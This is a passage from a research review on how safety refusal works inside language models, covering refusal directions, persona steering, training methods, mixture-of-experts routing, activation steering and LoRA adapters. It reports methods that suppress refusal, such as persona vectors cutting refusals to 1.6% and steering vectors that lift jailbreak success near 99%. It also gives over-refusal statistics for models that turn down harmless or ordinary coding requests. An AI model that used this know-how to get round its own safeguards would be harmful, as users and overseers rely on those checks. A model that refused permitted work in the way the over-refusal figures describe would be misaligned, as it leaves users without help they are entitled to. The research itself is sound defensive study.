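One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and directions extracted in different ways gave comparable control. General refusals came from an instruction to refuse everything, including ordinary questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Suppressing five directions failed to stop these refusals in Llama and made Qwen's text incoherent. Suppressing the safety directions had little effect on general refusals in either model. A company that instructs a customer-service model to decline unrelated questions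 may therefore be relying on a different mechanism from the one that blocks exploits.

Some of this gap could come from the method. Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from activations on harmful and harmless prompts, but the general ones from prompts joined to finished answers. The two sets might differ less if both came from the same point in the conversation.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a reason why safety refusals are so simple to control. Refusals in training data tend to open with the same words. When a training example teaches the model to begin its reply with token r, it pushes the activation at the last layer in the direction

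w_r − Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", every push contains the same w_r, and the changes pile up along a shared direction.

Labunets measures how varied the opening tokens of refusals are by their stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions a set of vectors spreads across. Here it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token, so it is 1.25 if one opening accounts for 80% of refusals and 4 if four openings are equally common. In OLMo 2 1B, more varied openings were associated with more varied changes to the activations, and made refusal harder to suppress through a single direction. Varying the openings might be an easy way to strengthen refusal training, but the evidence comes from one small model, and an attacker could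 try suppressing several directions.

### Persona and the last step

A model can also form a decision to refuse and then fail to act on it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied how refusal depends on a model's persona, the character it takes on in its replies. They compared activations under opposite persona instructions to find a direction for a compliant persona, then shifted two models' activations along it. On 313 harmful prompts, this lowered the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

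When Llama stopped refusing, it usually didn't give a useful answer. Zhong and Li classed 42.2% of its outputs as compliance and 56.2% as degenerate, which covers incoherent text and partial leaks. Counting only refusals would have overstated how much harmful help the model gave.

The persona and refusal directions are close to perpendicular, with cosine similarities of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the push doesn't simply cancel the refusal signal. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but that the compliant persona stops the late layers from expressing it. In support, strengthening the refusal signal at layer 14 of Llama barely restored refusals, while strengthening it at layers 22 and 24 brought the refusal rate back to 65.5%.

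The researchers rely most on a different test, in which removing the persona component at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%. But they had also added the persona at layer 20, so removing it there largely undid their intervention. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative, because other layers had already processed the altered activations. The refusal rate recovered to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that layer left it at 1.6%. This suggests that the persona interferes with refusal late in the network, at least in these two models.

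A model's default persona may have much less effect on refusal than its judgement does. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that suppressing a persona direction in OLMo 3 changed the model's decision on only one of 100 requests, while suppressing a direction linked to its judgement changed 12.

A role-play persona also limits what a developer can achieve by strengthening the refusal signal alone. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines role-play attacks, including on language models that aren't transformers. In one experiment, 38.0% of attacks still succeeded after the researchers amplified the refusal direction. Suppressing the persona as well reduced this to 17.5%. When they suppressed only the persona, 79.5% of attacks succeeded, because this removed the role-play without making the model refuse.

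### Three ways of training a refusal

Most of these studies examine finished chat models, so they can't show how the choice of training method affects refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from three base models and trained each in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses only example answers and refusals.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds written reasoning about whether a request is safe before each answer or refusal.
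- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and trains it to favour the preferred one.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two sets of harmful prompts, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the percentage of harmless but alarming-looking requests from XSTest that the models refused.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
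|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base model | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | Supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Base model | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | Supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Base model | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | Supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
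| | With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success throughout, but every model trained with it refused about a third of the harmless requests. Supervised fine-tuning led to both more successful attacks and more refusals of harmless requests, so over-refusal isn't simply a result of stopping attacks. Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its training data. It needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000, most of them harmless.

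The training methods also produced different refusal mechanisms. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO peaked at around layers 22 to 30 and then declined, while the signal from training with reasoning rose gradually through the network.

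Nguyen and colleagues argue that good safety training should have three properties. Refusal should be spread over many components, so that it doesn't depend on a few fragile ones. Making the model safer shouldn't reduce its general ability. And developers should be able to correct its safety behaviour with small, local changes. No method achieved all three. ORPO spread refusal evenly across Gemma's components, but the model over-refused, and adjusting a single attention head made this worse. Training with reasoning nearly eliminated Gemma's over-refusal and left its behaviour partly correctable. But the model had to write out its reasoning, which made it more expensive to run, and it scored 40% to 44% on a sample of MMLU questions, compared with 53% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning.

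In any model, refusal that is spread across many components may be hard to correct. If many components contribute about equally, changing one of them should have little effect, whether an attacker or a developer changes it. Spreading refusal out doesn't imply a loss of capability in the same way, and better training might avoid that loss. The experiments covered only models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and left out methods that train a model on its own fresh outputs, as reinforcement learning usually does. The measurements were also somewhat unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

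### Safety experts

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the single MLP block in each layer with several smaller networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token and combines their outputs. If refusal depended on a handful of experts, someone with access to the weights could disable them and leave most of the model unchanged.

*SAFEX* (2025) argues that refusal depends on a small group of experts. Its method compares the experts most active on plain harmful requests with those most active on jailbreak versions of the same requests. Supposedly, the experts active on both detect harmful content, and those active only on the plain requests control refusal. In a Qwen3 model with 6,144 experts, disabling 12 control experts cut the refusal rate by 22%. That is a large effect for 0.2% of the experts, although most refusals remained.

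In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that counting only the top-ranked expert for each token can exaggerate this concentration. Counted that way, a few experts stand out on harmful requests in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. But the model uses four experts per token and weights them almost equally, with the top one getting only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Together the four receive 15% of the router's probability, barely more than the 12.5% that any four of the 32 experts in a layer would get by chance. When the researchers counted all four, most of the apparent concentration disappeared, and the entropy of expert use, which measures how evenly the work is spread, rose by 38%.

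*SAFEX* also credits one expert per token in its formula, so the same doubt applies to how it identifies safety experts. Its result from disabling the 12 experts is more robust, because disabling them directly measures their effect on refusals.

Individual experts can still carry a substantial refusal signal. Marbut and colleagues derived refusal directions from the outputs of single experts in three models and used them to suppress refusal. On average, one expert's direction achieved 78% of the effect of a whole-layer direction at the best location for it, and 54% at the location that worked best for the whole layer. The router chose some experts more often for harmful requests, but the size of this difference poorly predicted how well an expert's direction worked. Experts selected by this measure did better than randomly chosen ones in GPT-OSS, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE.

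The experts' share also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. At fixed locations, directions from the experts achieved 76% of the whole-layer effect without a system prompt, but 46% when the system prompt contained safety instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention blocks carry more of the refusal when it comes from instructions, while the experts carry more of what the model learned in training. They didn't test this by isolating the attention blocks, but it would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that suppressing the safety directions does little to stop a model from refusing when it has been told to refuse everything.

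## Steering a frozen model through its activations

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so when a trained model gets worse at something harmless, the training may have damaged the skill itself. Steering rules this out because the developer adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Steering is therefore the cleanest test of whether a developer can constrain one use of a model without affecting the others.

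### Adding a vector

A common way to build a steering vector is to contrast two versions of the same text. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, start with multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait and the other its opposite. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and record the residual stream at that letter. The two runs differ only in that letter, so subtracting one activation from the other leaves mostly what distinguishes the answers. The average difference over many questions is the steering vector v.

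To build a refusal vector, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 pairs of response openings, one a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and the other compliant ("Sure! Let me"). They then found the direction along which the activations for refusing and complying differed most. Because both openings in a pair follow the same instruction, the vector should capture refusal without also capturing harm, which Arditi and colleagues' method can't guarantee.

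While the model runs, the developer adds the vector to the residual stream at one or more layers:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The same α can also have a weak effect at one layer and a strong effect at another, because activations differ in size. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore measures strength as the length of αv divided by the typical length of h. If those lengths are 20 and 100, the relative strength is 0.2. The best layer also varies by model, from roughly 35% to 52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models Raj tested to 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen 2.5 7B.

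### Steering everything or only some requests

The term αv is the same whatever the user asks. Suppose v is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, and a model refuses whenever an activation lies more than 6 units along v. The model currently answers all three requests in the table, but the developer wants it to refuse only the last. The third column shows the result of steering every request with α = 2. The last column shows the result of steering only requests that score above 0.5 on a separate harm detector.

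| Request | Position before steering | Every request steered | Detector score | Only scores above 0.5 steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Explain a published exploit | 5.0 | 7.0, refused | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Write a new exploit, in disguised wording | 4.8 | 6.8, refused | 0.7 | 6.8, refused |

No other value of α would solve the problem in the third column. Adding the same amount to every request keeps them in the same order, and the harmless question about a published exploit starts out closer to refusal than the disguised request. The model still answers the bug-fix request, but steering changes that request's activation too. If it was (2, 2), it is now (3.2, 3.6), and the later layers generate the code from the changed values.

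Conditional steering changes the activations only when a detector fires. The formula becomes h ← h + f·αv, where f is 1 if the detector fires and 0 otherwise. This helps only if the detector measures something other than the model's position along the refusal direction. Such a detector is possible because models represent harm and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues found.

Lee and colleagues' version, CAST, uses a second vector, the condition vector, as its detector. They derived it from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. At an early layer, CAST measures how closely the activation lines up with the condition vector. If the result is on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector at later layers. In Qwen 1.5 1.8B, CAST raised refusals of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%. This was a fairly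 easy test of the detector because the harmless test prompts came from the same collection of instructions as the harmless examples used to build it.

### What a constant push costs

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to every input in three models, at a strength that stopped at least 99% of the jailbreaks they tried. The share of safe questions answered in XSTest fell from 92.4% to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 82.0% to 6.0% for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen 2.5 7B still answered 71.6% of the safe questions, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 1%. The scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Either way, Qwen's users lost a skill they were permitted to use, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

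Those were strong pushes. Raj limited how much steering could lower a model's scores on three general benchmarks, then chose the α with the largest effect within that limit for each model, trait and direction. The tests covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven traits, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). With a limit of 1 percentage point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. With a limit of 3 points, Raj steered in 55 cases, and 40 of those settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions.

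The settings chosen under the 3-point limit also lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, which was not one of the three protected benchmarks. The test used only 64 mathematics problems, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result.

Steering can cause these losses because skills and dispositions share the residual stream, so a vector meant to change a disposition also alters the activations that the model uses for arithmetic. Freezing the weights ensures that the skill returns when the steering is switched off, but it doesn't prevent the model from performing worse during steering.

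Dispositions interfere with one another in the same way. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored 67 behaviours in three models while steering one behaviour at a time. Each steering vector shifted about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random vectors moved scores by about 0.007, so the side effects come from the particular directions rather than from adding just any vector. Many of the side effects made the model either more elaborate or more terse.

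### Better-targeted vectors

The natural reply is that these are faults of crude steering, and that a developer could avoid them by steering only where it is needed. AlphaSteer is an ambitious attempt to do this. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, so the push depends on the activation:

h ← h + λΔh

Here λ sets the steering strength. Sheng and colleagues first collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component, which approximate their null space. They restrict Δ to those directions, so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts, and, within them, fit Δ so that Δh is close to the refusal vector for malicious prompts. With this steering, Llama 3.1 8B blocked 91.9% of jailbreaks, up from 48.0%. It still answered 91.2% of the safe XSTest questions and scored 84% on GSM8K, slightly above its original 81%.

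With CAST, all three models scored 0% on both sets of mathematics problems in the same comparison. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the detector misclassifying mathematics as malicious requests. A detector that misclassifies a whole subject can thus harm performance on that subject as much as adding a vector to every input does.

Sheng and colleagues tested their own method against its rivals. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) compared several methods independently and on harder cases. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless requests that shared either its structure or its alarming words. A well-targeted method should make the model refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones.

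The table shows average results, in percent, for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. AdaSteer sets the strength of two vectors separately for each prompt. One pushes the model towards refusal, and the other counteracts that push on harmless requests.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4 | 98.4 |
| Vector added to every request | 90.2 | 51.5 |
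| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 |

Targeting helps, and only some of the improvement comes from refusing less overall. Gemma 3 4B refused about 87% of harmful requests with either AdaSteer or the constant vector, but it answered 86.7% of harmless requests with AdaSteer and only 28.4% with the constant vector.

However, AlphaSteer doesn't eliminate the damage. With it, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73.8% of the harmless requests, a much smaller share than in Sheng and colleagues' test. Most of the harmless requests the model refused resembled harmful ones in form but not in vocabulary. The null-space approach is likely to have this weakness because it protects harmless prompts only to the extent that they resemble the sample used to define the null space. AlphaSteer also lowered MMLU scores by about 10 points in both Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

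A general benchmark can fail to show that steering makes a model refuse more harmless requests. CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell by 26.3 points.

No single method works best in every model. In Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, AlphaSteer had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests (79.7%) but the lowest answer rate on harmless ones (74.8%). With the constant vector, which did so much damage in the small models, Scout answered 94.5% of harmless requests but refused only 62.5% of harmful ones. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that adjusting the steering strength for each token gave a better trade-off than AlphaSteer in three models. In its tests, AlphaSteer's losses were largest in Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost none. Jafari, Xue and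 Salim conclude in *MetaSteer* (2026) that nobody has yet established a general way to steer effectively while preserving a model's capabilities.

### Steering that weakens refusal

Developers may also want to steer an overcautious model to be more helpful, but this could make it easier to misuse. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for reducing over-refusal in four models. They checked whether each steered model still handled plain harmful requests safely, then repeated the test with 25 jailbreak prompts placed in front of 100 harmful requests.

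Before steering, Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of 97% on plain harmful requests. Most of the methods changed this by 4 points or less, and the worst lowered it by 10. Steering lowered its score on jailbreaks by 19 to 30 points, from 55%. In return, the model answered only 4 to 10 percentage points more of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in one test set. The other three models lost 5 to 18 points on jailbreaks.

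Better targeting did not prevent this. For four of the methods, Goyal and Daumé included harmful requests with refusals among the examples so that the vectors would preserve proper refusals. The fifth method removes the part of the vector that lines up with the direction for proper refusals, but Llama still lost 25 points on jailbreaks under it.

Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss to a shift in the model's activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a jailbreak prompt moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that look harmless will therefore also make it more willing to answer these disguised harmful ones. A detector that reads the same activations could fail for the same reason. Developers can tune the steering on known jailbreaks, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this may not work against new ones.

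A steering vector can make a model easier to jailbreak even if it was built for a purpose unrelated to refusal. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built one that makes models answer in JSON, a structured data format, by contrasting ordinary requests with the same requests plus an instruction to use JSON. In Llama 2 7B, for example, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But vectors of this kind, built entirely from harmless data, also made automated jailbreaks more successful, with success rates of nearly 99% in some cases. The attackers could only send prompts and had no control over the steering. Xiong and colleagues argue that the steering favours structured or compliant openings, so replies are less likely to begin with a refusal.

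### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for such losses. They steered six models towards various traits and found that the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait. They argue that the effect depended on how much each steering vector overlapped with the refusal direction.

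For example, suppose the vector for some unrelated trait is (1, −2) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, so each unit of steering also pushes the model 1 unit away from refusing. Subtracting −1 times the refusal direction from the trait vector removes the overlap and gives (1.6, −1.2), which is at right angles to the refusal direction.

In five of the six models, the vectors' similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in their effect on jailbreak success, but in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B, it explained almost none. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the vectors, the average effect in the five larger models shrank by only about 15% to 25%. If overlap with that direction were the whole cause, removing it should have eliminated most of the effect. They suggest that refusal may depend on several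 directions, or that later layers may recreate the part they removed.

Ong and colleagues' results are a more serious challenge, because they found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Li and colleagues measured the success of jailbreaks, while Ong and colleagues scored refusal on a mixture of mostly harmless and borderline requests. But Ong and colleagues also identify a general problem with using similarity to predict side effects, which is that two vectors have a single similarity score even when steering with one affects the other's behaviour differently than the reverse. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that clearly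 affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects of this kind.

Ong and colleagues had more success by estimating how a push would change as it passed through later layers. For the side effects it ranked as largest, their method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. That could help a developer decide which behaviours to test first, but the developer still needs to test a vector against jailbreaks even if it looks unrelated to refusal.

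## Safety adapters on frozen weights

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen network. Ordinary training determines both the direction and the strength of its effect, whereas a developer who steers a model has to find a vector and then search for a strength that works. Like steering, an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can still interfere with the model's skills while it is switched on.

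### Low-rank updates

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A transformer's blocks consist mostly of large matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and has the model use this sum in its place:

W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions the update can use, and the constant α sets the update's scale. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves as before.

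The saving is large when r is small. A 5,000 by 14,000 matrix contains 70 million numbers. A rank-1 update to it trains 19,000 numbers, 5,000 in B and 14,000 in A, which is less than 0.03% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

With rank 1, A turns the input x into a single number, and B is the direction in which the output moves:

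output = Wx + α(Ax)B

Suppose α = 1, A = (0.3, −0.2) and B = (1, 2). A harmless request with activation (2, 3) gives Ax = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the adapter doesn't change the output. A harmful request with activation (4, 1) gives Ax = 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the adapter shifts the output by (1, 2). A plain steering vector would shift both outputs by the same amount. A rank-1 adapter can therefore act like conditional steering without a separate detector, as long as training finds an A that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

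### The safety tax

Much of the interest in safety adapters comes from a problem with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. One version of the replies gave a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the other included longer reasoning. They then tested the model on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new requests.

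| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on replies with reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Huang and colleagues call this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax. Ten minutes of training on short refusals made the model safe but left it worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason at length. Training a different reasoning model on replies that included reasoning lowered its accuracy on the science questions by only 1 percentage point, but reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

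*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. That definition doesn't distinguish a skill the model has lost from one it still has but refuses to use, and there are signs that refusals cause some of the drop. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) note in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that fully fine-tuned models often refuse ordinary coding problems. Some coding tests supply the opening words of the answer, which gets these models to write the code anyway. They suspect that this is why earlier work found surprisingly high coding scores after full fine-tuning, and they removed the opening words from their own tests.

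*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attempts to reduce the safety tax by building better safety data and by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. LoRA goes further and freezes all the original parameters.

### Safety training with rank 1

Xue and Mirzasoleiman first measured how full safety fine-tuning changes the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model. In most layers, the change spread across many directions, with a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Yet earlier work, including that of Arditi and colleagues, suggested that one or a few directions are enough to control refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman reasoned that most of the changes were unnecessary for safety and might have harmed reasoning. A low-rank update would prevent most of these changes.

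They tested this on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two based on Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and one on Llama (8 billion). In the main experiment, they applied rank-1 LoRA only to the MLP blocks. They trained all three models on the short-refusal data that had done so much damage in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

Llama Guard 3 classified the answers to two sets of harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The reasoning tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and two sets of programming problems, with eight attempts at each question.

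LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. Performance dropped slightly in places, such as programming for the 14-billion-parameter model, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapter in the largest model. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit, and adding LoRA to the attention blocks didn't help much. Within the MLP blocks, adapting only the "up-projection", a matrix that expands the vector before further processing, worked at least as well as adapting everything. Adapting only the middle third of the layers gave results close to adapting all of them, and better than adapting only early or late layers. This fits the evidence that the harm signal matters most partway through the network.

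However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, which they considered out of scope because jailbreaks usually call for other defences, such as outside classifiers. Their safety scores therefore measure how the models respond to direct requests for harmful help. This matters for ordinary users, but it is little evidence of how the models would respond to adversarial ones. A rank-1 refusal might be unusually fragile, because every refusal in the training data opens with the same thought, and Labunets found that uniform openings made refusal easier to suppress through a single direction.

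### Why a small update might spare a large skill

To explain their results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a much simpler system, in which the original skill and the new task are both linear maps. The two maps are learned from inputs in perpendicular directions, but the new task's training data also contain faint noise along the directions that the original skill uses.

Let C be the error of a model that always outputs zero. Full fine-tuning, run to convergence, learns the new task perfectly. But the noise contains no information about the new task, so fine-tuning sets all the weights that respond to the noise to zero. Those weights carried the original skill, and the error on that skill rises to at least C.

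LoRA can't delete so much, because it has only r directions to work with. It uses as many as it needs for the new task and spends any spare ones on deleting the strongest directions of the original skill. If the noise is faint enough, the damage is at most about

error on the original skill ≤ C × (spare ranks) / (intrinsic dimension of the skill)

The intrinsic dimension is the skill's stable rank. If a skill spreads evenly over 10 directions and LoRA has two spare ranks, the error is at most 0.2C. If the skill spreads evenly over 100 directions, the bound falls to 0.02C. LoRA's rank r can also be too low: LoRA can't learn the new task well if the task spreads over many more than r directions.

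The theory predicts that LoRA will work best when refusal is simple and the preserved skill is complex. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think this describes reasoning models, but they didn't measure the intrinsic dimension of reasoning. The theory also assumes that full fine-tuning runs to convergence, whereas their runs stopped after five passes through the data. And it assumes that the two tasks use separate directions, which is one of the main things in doubt for real models.

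The researchers tried to check the prediction on Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, an ordinary chat model without reasoning training. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and usefulness on this model. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning and so tolerates less damage. But this model was also much smaller than the others and its usefulness was tested differently, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

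### Safety in an orthogonal subspace

Results are more favourable for larger chat models. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. They also tested the models on jailbreaks from other collections. The table compares full fine-tuning on the safety data alone, full fine-tuning on the safety data plus 12,000 general examples, and LoRA on the safety data alone. All figures are percentages.

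| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Knowledge, MMLU | Mathematics, MATH-500 | Code, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| | Full, mixed | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 | 79.9 |
| | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
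| | Full, mixed | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 64.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
| | Full, safety only | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| | Full, mixed | 29.4 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 39.9 |
| | LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

LoRA blocked more jailbreaks than full fine-tuning on mixed data and usually preserved at least as much ability. Full fine-tuning on safety data left some models with MMLU scores of 6% or 9%. Guessing on this four-choice test would score 25%, so these models were mostly not giving answers. Mou and colleagues found on inspection that models trained this way often refused harmless requests, so much of their knowledge was probably still there.

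The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer a safe response to a harmful one, LoRA preserved ability, but 29.4% of attacks still succeeded against Qwen and 40.0% against Mistral.

To explain why LoRA does so little damage, Mou and colleagues compare the input directions that each original weight matrix amplifies most with those that its update amplifies most. The greatest cosine similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA changed the weights by a larger total amount in most layers, yet it moved the activations less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks. The direction of a weight change therefore seems to matter more than its size.

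Low similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the separation exists before training begins. The matrix A, which determines what the adapter responds to, starts out random, and two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016. The random start can't explain all of the separation, though, because adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on finance and programming overlapped more with the original directions and did more damage to general ability.

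*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that the directions with the strongest effect on harmful behaviour also strongly affect useful behaviour, and that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping regions. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an update can add refusals while avoiding a matrix's main directions, even if the model's existing safe behaviour is thoroughly mixed with its other abilities.

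The studies differ on how rank affects the original skill. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, too high a rank damages it, whereas Mou and colleagues found slightly more damage when the rank was too low. Mou and colleagues also succeeded with chat models, on which Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapter did poorly. The studies used different model sizes, training data and ranks, so the results don't show which of these caused the difference.

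Neither main comparison included harmless requests that sound alarming, where over-refusal is most likely. *Safin-1* (2026) measured over-refusal when it compared LoRA with another add-on, a stored "safety state". LoRA caused substantially more over-refusal and, on average, blocked fewer jailbreaks. *CLEAR* (2026) tries to avoid affecting harmless requests by varying the adapter's strength. It first runs each prompt with the adapter off to compute a risk score g, then uses the weights W + gΔW, where ΔW is the LoRA update. When g is close to zero, the model behaves almost as it would without the adapter.

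### An adapter at the input

A developer can also put the trained part in front of the model instead of inside it. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a small transformer to adapt the system prompt to each request by changing the vectors that represent it, rather than its text. The transformer takes in the vectors of the user's request and passes the altered system prompt to the frozen model. Training the transformer makes the frozen model more likely to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones.

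In Llama 2 7B, which was overcautious, Sysformer reduced refusals of harmless requests from 70% to 7%, but also reduced refusals of harmful ones from 100% to 90%. In Phi 3.5 mini, which rarely refused requests, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 10% to 90% and refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 20%. These percentages come from test sets of only 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues also compared Sysformer with LoRA on five models and two sets of requests, measuring the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. Sysformer had the larger gap in five of the ten comparisons, LoRA in four, and they tied in one. The input module is competitive with LoRA, but not clearly better.

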